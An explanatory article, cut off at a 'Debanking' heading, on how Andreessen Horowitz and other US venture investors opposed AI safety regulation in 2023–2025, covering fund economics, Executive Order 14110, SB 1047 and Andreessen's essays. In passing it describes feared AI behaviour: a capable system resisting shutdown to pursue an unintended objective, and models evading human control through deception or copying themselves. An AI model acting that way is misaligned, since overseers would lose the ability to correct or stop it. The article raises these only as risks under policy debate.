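# Silicon Valley investors' political turn against AI safety regulation, 2023–2025

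## What do venture investors do, and what AI rules were proposed in 2023?

Venture capitalists put other people's money into young private companies in exchange for shares. Between 2023 and 2025, some of the most prominent ones in the United States became organised opponents of AI safety regulation, meaning rules intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as mandatory testing, reporting, licensing or developer liability. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the firm Andreessen Horowitz (usually written a16z), led this opposition. They endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and fought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In 2025 their firm helped finance Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Other investors disagreed with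 Andreessen and Horowitz, some of them vocally.

The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how these investors make money and what rules governments had proposed when the investors began to object.

### How a venture fund makes money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, known as limited partners, who are mostly pension funds, university endowments, foundations and rich families. The firm's own partners choose the investments, buying stakes in dozens of start-ups over the first few years. They often hold these stakes for a decade, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The fund gets its money back when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange, but quite often an investment returns nothing.

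Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in many venture funds, shared its records with a16z, so there is decent data on how often venture investments lose money. Evans's *In praise of failure* described just over 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014, about half of which returned less than the funds had put in. Dixon's *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (2015), which also drew on Horsley Bridge's records, reported that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of all returns. At those rates, a fund that made fifty investments would lose money on about twenty-five and get more than half of its returns from three. Surprisingly, the best funds lost money on investments more often than good funds did, but made up for it with bigger winners. Among investments that returned more than ten times the stake, Dixon put the average return at almost 70 times for the best funds and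 around 20 times for good ones.

A rule that limits how large a venture fund's one great success can grow, or makes it harder to sell, threatens the source of most of the fund's returns. Investors have little reason to mind a rule that makes failure slightly more expensive, since half the portfolio fails anyway. But these incentives alone don't determine which rules an investor will oppose, because someone with shares in an established AI company might benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

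The partners collect an annual management fee, typically 2% of the fund, whether or not the investments go well. They also take carried interest, a share of the fund's profit, typically 20%. In *New data*, a summary of fund records from the software company Carta, Walker (2025) found that these rates were still the norm and that the median venture manager put in only 1.7% of the fund's money.

In a $1 billion fund on those terms, the partners contribute $17 million and collect roughly $20 million a year in fees. If the investments return $3 billion, the profit is $2 billion, and the partners keep $400 million of it (ignoring fees). If they return only $800 million, the partners get no carried interest and lose about $3.4 million of their own contribution, far less than one year's fees. The partners can therefore gain a great deal from a huge success while risking little if the fund does badly.

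The United States also taxes carried interest at a lower top rate than management fees, generally 23.8% compared with 37%, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Treatment of Carried Interest*. Supporters think raising the rate would discourage investment, while critics think the lower rate mainly benefits fund managers.

### The investors

Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, and co-founded Netscape, where Horowitz also worked. They started a16z in 2009. Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that the firm had raised over $15 billion, which he put at more than 18% of American venture money for 2025. Garfinkle (2026) considered it the most controversial brand in the business in *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion*. The firm's political slogan is "Little Tech", which Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined in *The Little Tech Agenda* as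 technology start-ups, in contrast to the big incumbents.

David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace software company Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and then founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, according to Craft Ventures' *David Sacks*. He later became Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who runs the investment firm Social Capital, co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and is a partner at Founders Fund. He also made the first outside investment in Facebook, according to Founders Fund's *Peter Thiel*. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir founder, manages the investment firm 8VC, which has more than $6 billion, according to his *Biography*.

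Vinod Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and later joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. There he invested in Juniper Networks, an internet equipment maker that returned 2,500 times Kleiner's money, according to Fortune's *Vinod Khosla*. He launched his own firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004. In 2019 it invested $50 million in OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Khosla Ventures' *Vinod Khosla* describes the firm as OpenAI's first venture investor.

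Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, became a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Ron Conway founded SV Angel, which makes small early investments in many start-ups, and he has long been active in San Francisco politics. Y Combinator takes a small stake in each of several hundred start-ups a year and coaches their founders for about three months.

Thiel, Sacks and Hoffman worked together at PayPal but ended up on different sides in 2024.

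### The kinds of rule under discussion

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring legislators in several countries were considering how to respond. Most of the ideas were borrowed from other industries.

Licensing, the most far-reaching proposal, would require a developer to get a government permit before training or releasing a model above some level of capability, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework. People who suspect large AI companies of wanting rules that shut out their rivals have cited Altman's testimony ever since.

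Mandatory testing before release could be much lighter than licensing, or could amount to the same thing, depending on what happens after a bad result. If a regulator can block the release, the developer effectively needs a licence. If the developer only has to record and report the result, the burden is mostly paperwork. In the tests, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave or help with something dangerous, a practice called red-teaming. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

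A reporting rule requires developers to tell the government what they are building. Because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, these rules usually relied on a compute threshold, applying to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Developers can estimate this amount in advance, and small companies fall below the threshold automatically. But computation is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and as chips improve, a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today may cover mid-sized start-ups in a few years.

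Liability rules apply after harm has occurred. They determine, for example, whether the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model can sue its developer or only the attacker. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer who took reasonable care might owe nothing, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay regardless. A liability system needs no inspectors, but a young company may find it very hard to insure itself against a rare and enormous claim.

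A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Many start-ups depend on open-weight models because they can build products without renting a model from OpenAI or Google. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A law could therefore end open-weight releases without banning them, by making developers legally responsible for what strangers do with modified copies.

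### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. Section 4.2 contained the duties for developers (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

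Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". By this he meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The examples included helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards to the product did not take a model out of the definition. Each company had to keep the government informed about:

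- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

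The order also set provisional thresholds, which Commerce could replace, because a company can't just look up whether its model is dangerous. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. A cluster exactly at that limit would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

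By outside estimates, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, was at about a fifth of the general threshold. So the order probably covered no general-purpose model that existed when Biden signed it. A training run big enough to qualify would have cost roughly $100 million. A well-funded start-up could reach the biological threshold, which was a thousand times lower.

Congress had passed no law for any of this. Biden based the reporting rule for developers on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. Critics doubted that the act covered routine reporting by software companies. For the rules on cloud computing, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He told Commerce to propose regulations that would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models,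 and foreign resellers to check who their customers were. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version of the developers' reporting rule, with quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

The order forbade little, considering how much argument it caused. Developers needed no licence to train or release a model, their models had no test to pass, and they faced no new liability. On open weights, Biden cited "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as substantial security risks, and asked only for a public consultation and a report. The report came out in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks without restricting open weights for the time being. Parts of the order look friendly to start-ups. Biden promised small developers a competitive market, warned about dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data, and told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists.

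Biden's executive order did more than require reporting. In the Federal Register text, the administration's principles include testing AI systems and reducing their risks before they are used. Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, release and use of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Someone who already feared licensing could reasonably see this as a first step towards it, and several of the investors did.

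Two days after the signing, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park that began intergovernmental talks on frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to keep meeting, but the declaration placed no obligations on companies.

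### Timeline, June 2023 to December 2025

- 6 June 2023: Andreessen publishes the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park.
- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 5 July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz publish *The Little Tech Agenda* and announce that their firm will support or oppose politicians according to their stance on start-ups.
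- 16 July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump on their podcast.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidential election.
- 5 December 2024: Trump picks Sacks as White House "AI and crypto czar", a part-time post that lets him stay at Craft Ventures, as Nover, in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, reported.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Order 14110 the same day, through an order that Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists as Executive Order 14148.
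- 23 January 2025: Trump orders a review of everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and calls for an AI action plan, in a text that the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance criticises AI safety regulation at a summit in Paris, and the United States declines to sign the closing declaration.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, an attempt at preemption (a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same subject).
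- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- Late August 2025: Leading the Future launches, with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z and other backers.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier models.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- Later in December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models.

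## What did these investors argue against AI safety regulation?

Andreessen wrote most of the case against regulation. He published two long essays in 2023, then a short political platform with Horowitz in July 2024. In June 2023 he mostly argued that AI wasn't dangerous in the ways people feared, but by July 2024 he and Horowitz mostly argued that start-ups deserved a fair chance against large companies.

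Andreessen wrote the first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. He rejected four common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with hateful and false speech, take all the jobs, and make inequality crippling. He accepted a fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and added a danger of his own, that China might get ahead. He wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they could, and he wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

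### Baptists and bootleggers

Before answering fears about AI, Andreessen described two groups he thought were spreading them. He borrowed the idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought the sales were wrong, and bootleggers liked having no competition that day. Andreessen moved the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and applied it to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could end the world, and the bootleggers are AI chief executives who would make more money if the government kept new competitors out.

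Spelled out, with one step that he leaves implicit, the argument goes:

1. A complicated rule costs a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it costs a large company.
2. Large companies know this, so they lobby for such rules, and the sincere believers give them respectable cover.
3. The large companies are better at lobbying than the believers are, so they get the rules they want.
4. Therefore AI safety regulation will mostly create a protected cartel, even if the danger is real.

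Economists call this regulatory capture. Altman had given Andreessen a good example three weeks earlier by asking senators for a licensing agency. Licensing would favour a company with OpenAI's lawyers over one with six employees. Some supporters of regulation worried about this too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, testified beside Altman and asked for a safety review before wide release. Marcus, who doesn't fit either of Andreessen's categories very well, also warned the senators that badly designed rules would keep out small companies while achieving nothing.

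Andreessen's main precedent is weaker. He points out that the biggest American banks grew much larger after Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. But several of those banks had already acquired failing rivals in 2008, with the government's encouragement. Almost no new banks opened after 2010, which fits his theory, but very low interest rates had also made starting a bank less attractive.

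Andreessen went further in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with the economics writer James Pethokoukis. He said that wherever two to four companies control an industry and no start-ups innovate, a regulatory barrier is responsible "one hundred percent of the time". That can't be right, because Google has dominated web search for two decades even though nobody needs a licence to start a search engine. In AI, the cost of computing power keeps out most newcomers before any regulator gets involved.

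Knowing who would profit from a rule doesn't show whether the danger is real. Andreessen more or less concedes this when he writes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. So his argument is mainly a reason to design rules carefully. It is strong against licensing but much weaker against Biden's reporting requirement, whose general compute threshold spared small companies, at least at first.

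Andreessen also called AI safety researchers bootleggers, saying that universities and think tanks pay them "to be doomers". In notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs followed one of the links offered as proof and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs added that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds and never examines his own motives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the interviewer said he was wary of venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that everyone else was, of course, "pure as the driven snow".

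### Can a machine want to kill anyone?

Andreessen calls the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals have goals because evolution made them fight to survive, whereas AI did not evolve and is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He spends two paragraphs on this argument and many more on the people who worry about extinction.

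A machine can pursue a goal without being alive, as a guided missile does when it follows a plane. Safety researchers worry that training might produce a highly capable system with an objective its developers never intended, and that such a system would resist a shutdown because it couldn't reach its objective while switched off. This worry doesn't depend on the system being alive or malicious, so Andreessen's toaster comparison doesn't refute it, though it might still be wrong for other reasons.

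Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, raised a similar objection in a reply that June. Patel agreed with a lot of the essay, including the benefits of technology and the harm clumsy regulation can do, but complained that Andreessen never addressed the possibility that developers might fail to control very capable models. Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

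Some investors also disagreed with Andreessen. The venture capital firm Point Nine published a rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, which criticised him for psychoanalysing his opponents instead of answering them. Jacobs pointed out an inconsistency in Andreessen's essay, which describes AI early on as an "infinitely compassionate" tutor for every child and a few pages later as just code that doesn't want anything. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" was a figure of speech for helpful behaviour, but then AI could also behave harmfully without any real malice.

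Andreessen made a better argument when he asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that AI was getting into a danger zone. In 2023 safety researchers had no agreed answers. He thought it unreasonable to accept drastic restrictions because of a fear that nobody could test, and he cited proposals for airstrikes on data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had written that spring that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but as Jacobs noted, Yudkowsky is about as extreme as critics of AI get. The red-team results that Biden's order required were one way to start answering Andreessen's questions, and doubts about the evidence are a reason to want more tests.

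Marc Andreessen preferred to explain fear of AI by the psychology of the people who feel it. He suggested that some AI developers confess guilt to claim credit for something momentous. In the version of his argument on a16z's site, he also calls the AI risk movement a cult and compares it to sects that expect the end of the world. He has since made a calmer argument in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), where he maintains that utopians and doomers both expect change too quickly, because eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt. He may well be right about the speed, but slow change could still end in catastrophe.

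### Punish the crime and leave the model alone

Andreessen accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI, but he didn't think this called for rules on AI models. He argued that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes. He wasn't aware of any proposed misuse that was still legal, and if somebody found one, Congress could ban it. He also argued that because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers, stopping its spread would take something like a world government that watched every computer. He concluded that governments should enforce existing law and use AI for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities or detect new pathogens.

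a16z later turned this into its standard position. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, speaking as the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs, put it as a principle: regulate harmful use, not model development. For most everyday harms the principle makes sense. A bank that uses a model to discriminate against borrowers knows what it's doing with the model, and the developer may never find out.

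Andreessen was wrong that every bad use of AI was already illegal. In 2023, no federal law made it a crime to publish a fake sexual image of an adult without consent. Congress passed one in 2025. The example is also awkward for his critics, because Congress did what he had recommended and banned the use.

The principle of punishing misuse through criminal law works less well for rare and enormous harms. Criminal law deters people who expect to live and stand trial, and some terrorists don't. A conviction after a pandemic wouldn't bring back the people who died, and a developer can't recall open weights after somebody misuses them. When a system does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted, there may be no criminal to prosecute. Governments inspect aircraft rather than relying on manslaughter law alone to keep them safe.

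Andreessen answers that AI can also strengthen the defenders. In some fields it surely can, since a company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it before an attacker finds it. But viruses spread faster than vaccines can be made and distributed, so it's less obvious that defence wins in biology. Jacobs asked who would pay for this defence, given how little government Andreessen seemed to want.

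### The race with China

Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export that system around the world. He argued that whoever leads in AI will shape everyone else's future and that a country that slows itself down will lose the lead, so America should build and spread AI as fast as possible. He took his strategy, "We win, they lose," from Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War.

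Patel and many others who worried about AI safety agreed that it would be very bad for China to overtake the United States. The risk that a particular rule would let this happen depends on how much it slows American companies, which Andreessen does not estimate. China's own rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. Those rules are mostly about political control, but they are a heavier burden than anything in Order 14110.

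Andreessen's argument about China is also hard to reconcile with the same essay's support for unrestricted open-source AI. If American companies may publish any model's weights, Chinese companies can download them, which gives away part of the lead he wants to protect. He would presumably reply that the knowledge is already everywhere, but then it's hard to see how either country could win. The China argument also depends on his claim that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, because winning only helps if the winner can control what it has built. Someone who fears a loss of control will expect a race to make both sides cut corners, so the argument won't persuade them.

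### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, appeared on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,200 words long and consists mostly of short declarations beginning "We believe". Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that he had influence with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who had invited him to a forum on AI the following week.

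The manifesto's best-known claim is that slowing AI amounts to killing people. The reasoning is short:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, from causes such as car crashes and pandemics.
2. Anything that slows AI down postpones this, and people die in the meantime.
3. Letting someone die when you could have prevented it is as bad as killing them.
4. Therefore slowing AI is "a form of murder".

When Pethokoukis asked him to defend that line, Andreessen cited Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who distinguished the seen effects of a policy from the unseen ones. People notice when a drug kills a patient, but not when a patient dies because the drug they needed hasn't been invented yet. Economists have made this point about slow drug approval since the 1970s. It is a good point, but accepting it doesn't require calling regulators murderers.

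Andreessen's main historical example was nuclear power. He told Pethokoukis that Richard Nixon had called for a thousand nuclear plants, then created a Nuclear Regulatory Commission that approved no new plant for forty years. Meanwhile, millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned indoors. Some of this history is wrong. Gerald Ford signed the law that created the commission. It approved no new reactor construction for 34 years, from 1978 to 2012, but in that time it let dozens of reactors already under construction start running, and power companies cancelled many others because of cost. The families breathing wood smoke mostly live in poor countries without reliable grids, where an American regulator has little influence. Andreessen's argument is stronger for rich countries, which burned coal in place of the reactors they didn't build and lost many lives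 to the pollution.

He blames the slowdown on the precautionary principle, which he describes as the rule that nobody may use a new technology until someone has proved it harmless. Applied that strictly, it would have stopped almost everything, including the use of fire. He also says that people invented the principle to block nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. A licensing system might come close to the strict version, but a duty to report test results doesn't, because it doesn't require proof of harmlessness before use.

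But if unseen deaths count, then so do the unseen deaths in a catastrophe that a delay would have prevented. So it's worth comparing the two. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a year's delay costs 1 million lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. If the year buys a bigger reduction than that, it saves more lives on average than it costs. Changing the assumptions gives:

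| Assumption | Lives lost to the delay | Lives lost in the catastrophe | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 |
| AI would save ten times as many people | 10 million | 8 billion | 0.125 |
| AI would prevent every death in the world | about 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 |
| The catastrophe kills one person in a hundred | 1 million | 80 million | 1.25 |
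| The delay lasts a week | about 19,000 | 8 billion | 0.00024 |

The third row is the case most favourable to Andreessen if future generations aren't counted. Even if AI were about to abolish death, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut extinction risk by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Counting people not yet born would usually strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives and a year's delay would not.

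On the other hand, the estimate of a million lives might be too low. If a rule delays all AI progress by a year, every later advance also arrives a year late. The total loss then approaches the number of lives that mature AI would save in a year, which could be far more than AI would save next year. If that number is 10 million, the rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 80 million people by 12.5 percentage points to break even, and hardly any rule could be expected to do that.

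The most important question is whether the delay reduces the risk. If developers learn nothing useful about safety during the year, or if companies elsewhere carry on regardless, people die without any reduction in risk. If a less careful country takes the lead, the delay makes things worse. Andreessen thinks AI can't turn on humanity, so he sees no such risk for a delay to reduce. His argument that slowing AI is a form of murder therefore depends on his being right about that and about China. He also can't put the risk of catastrophe at zero, because he accepts that terrorists will use AI and lists bioweapons among the crimes they might commit.

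The calculation also assumes a year-long delay, but few of the rules proposed in 2023 would have delayed AI that long. A week of extra testing (last row) would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about one part in 400,000 to justify the delay.

To counter the suspicion that he was defending his own profits, Andreessen cited the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. By that estimate, the public loses most when technology slows down. But Nordhaus was estimating who gets the benefits of innovation, not who would bear the losses from a disaster. In June 2026, Andreessen still named regulation among the biggest barriers to progress in a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), in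 *Beyond P(doom)*).

### The list of enemies

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life" and lists twelve names it has used. The first is "existential risk". The others include "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", sustainability, corporate social responsibility and the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty, disease and environmental damage by 2030. He traces many of these ideas to communism.

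In the June essay, Andreessen had explained his hostility to "trust and safety", social media companies' term for removing abusive or illegal posts. He granted that every platform needs some limits, but thought that governments and activists always demand more once a system of restriction exists, and he expected the same with AI. He treated "AI alignment" as a name for this kind of speech control, though researchers had for years used the term to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Some people who fear censorship also fear losing control of AI, but equating alignment with speech control made it easy for Andreessen to dismiss both.

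Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called his argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself potentially powerful, but regretted that he had listed tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management as enemies. Andreessen's own firm had a written code of ethics, and Meta, where he sat on the board, employed a large trust and safety staff. It was also an odd time to attack risk management, because Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was on trial for fraud that month. Axios thought Andreessen was probably objecting to good ideas that people had taken too far. He never says where "too far" begins, so the list doesn't help readers tell a sensible safety rule from a bad one.

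Andreessen said that his was a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and that he was no utopian. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes both claims. In the manifesto, Andreessen does look forward to 50 billion people on Earth and a thousandfold increase in energy use. He told Pethokoukis that he expected only "slouching towards utopia", through small improvements made by flawed people. He also said he had tried to keep the text bipartisan and thought it could pass for the economic policy of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, though he endorsed Trump nine months later.

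Much of the manifesto's language comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose online movement that began in 2022 and whose supporters want to speed up technology, above all AI. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement many AI safety researchers belong to, and e/acc supporters call their opponents "decels". 404 Media pointed out that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. Those accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first in his list of "patron saints", ahead of Adam Smith. Andreessen says outright that he believes in accelerationism, and he takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist. However, he insists that the machine works for humans, whereas the founders of e/acc had written that they felt no particular allegiance to biological life.

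### Little Tech

By July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz had dropped most of the philosophy. Their *Little Tech Agenda* opened by calling bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups. It repeated the argument about bootleggers, who profit from regulation, but left out the Baptists, who sincerely believe in it. They argued that successful start-ups grow into incumbents, which then get the government to write rules that keep new start-ups out. As a result, innovation slows, productivity stagnates, and politics becomes a fight over who gets what. American military and economic power, which depends on technology, also declines.

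They blamed this partly on start-ups' absence from Washington, where large companies employ many lobbyists, and promised to make up for it "with all of our resources". Most of their complaints were about cryptocurrency enforcement, banks that dropped start-ups as customers, blocked acquisitions, defence contracts and a proposed tax on unrealised gains. They complained about AI policy in only one sentence, writing that the government was now encouraging agencies to hobble AI as those agencies had hobbled blockchain companies.

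Tech Policy Press mocked the agenda as self-serving and singled out its complaint about acquisitions. Andreessen and Horowitz want to protect start-ups from Google and Amazon, but they also want those companies to be free to buy start-ups. This position has some economic logic, because investors who can sell a start-up to a large company will fund more start-ups. But every such sale makes an incumbent bigger, which is at odds with a campaign against incumbents. The founders' view of government had also shifted a little. In 2023 Andreessen wanted AI start-ups to receive no government assistance, but a year later he and Horowitz were asking for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad.

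The agenda doesn't discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Its argument about fairness is therefore compatible with a safety law that applies only to the richest developers and exempts start-ups. California's legislature was already working on a bill roughly like that, and a16z was fighting it.

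## Why did they turn against the Biden administration?

Most of the complaints in Andreessen and Horowitz's July 2024 agenda had nothing to do with AI and predated ChatGPT. Gary Gensler, whom the crypto industry came to regard as its main enemy, took over the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2021. Lina Khan, a critic of big technology companies, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) two months later. Biden first proposed a minimum tax on very rich people in March 2022. The complaint about defence contracts is even older. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014, and Palantir sued the Army in 2016, because they thought the military was shutting them out.

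### Before Biden

Andreessen traces his disillusionment to 2013. In the Hoover Institution's *It's Morning Again in America*, an interview after the 2024 election, he described an unwritten bargain he calls "the Deal". A technology founder could build a company, get rich and give the money away, and in return the press and the government would admire and support him. Andreessen liked this bargain and backed Democrats for president from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, except in 2012, when he backed Mitt Romney.

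Andreessen thinks the Deal started to fall apart when young employees at social media companies began demanding action against hate speech and misinformation. He sat on Facebook's board and heard some of the first arguments about how to define those terms. By 2018 or 2019 he was "starting to really wonder what was going on". In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he said rebuilding his view of politics took him six years. The demands he first blames came from inside private companies, and Biden was not responsible for them.

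He was already hostile to the government when it began to work on AI. In July 2023, three months before Biden's executive order, Fortune (2023) quoted him describing a government "very much hating the tech companies right now".

### Cryptocurrency

Horowitz has called a16z the largest blockchain investor in the world, so the firm had a lot to lose from a hostile SEC. The legal question was whether a crypto token is a security, like a share or a bond. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, people are buying a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work. Gensler thought most tokens met the test. If he was right, the companies issuing them generally had to register them and publish disclosures, and the exchanges trading them had to register too. Few had done so. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, a large exchange that a16z had invested in.

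Andreessen and Horowitz thought Gensler was making up the law through lawsuits. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted their accusation that the SEC was "going outside the law" to crush an industry. Andreessen later told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that the agency wouldn't define its rules and ruined companies with Wells notices, according to Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. A Wells notice is a private letter in which SEC staff say they intend to recommend charges and invite a reply, though companies often disclose the notices themselves. Andreessen wrongly described it as a public announcement of a future lawsuit.

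Gensler answered that the rules were decades old and the industry was ignoring them. The court rulings were mixed. In 2023 one judge ruled that the company Ripple had broken the law by selling its token directly to institutions, but not by selling it anonymously on exchanges. Another judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead in March 2024. But in January 2025 an appeals court ruled that the SEC hadn't properly explained its refusal to write rules for crypto, which was close to what the investors had been saying for years.

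In May 2024, Biden himself vetoed a resolution to scrap SEC accounting guidance that made it expensive for banks to hold crypto for their customers. Schumer and several other Democratic senators had voted for the resolution. Biden said scrapping the guidance would put consumers and investors at risk.

Hetzner noticed that Andreessen and Horowitz had left FTX out of their explanation for the crackdown. The exchange had collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and any SEC chair would have faced pressure to act after that. The investors had a decent case that Gensler should have written clearer rules, but much less evidence that he wanted to destroy the industry.

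### Debanking

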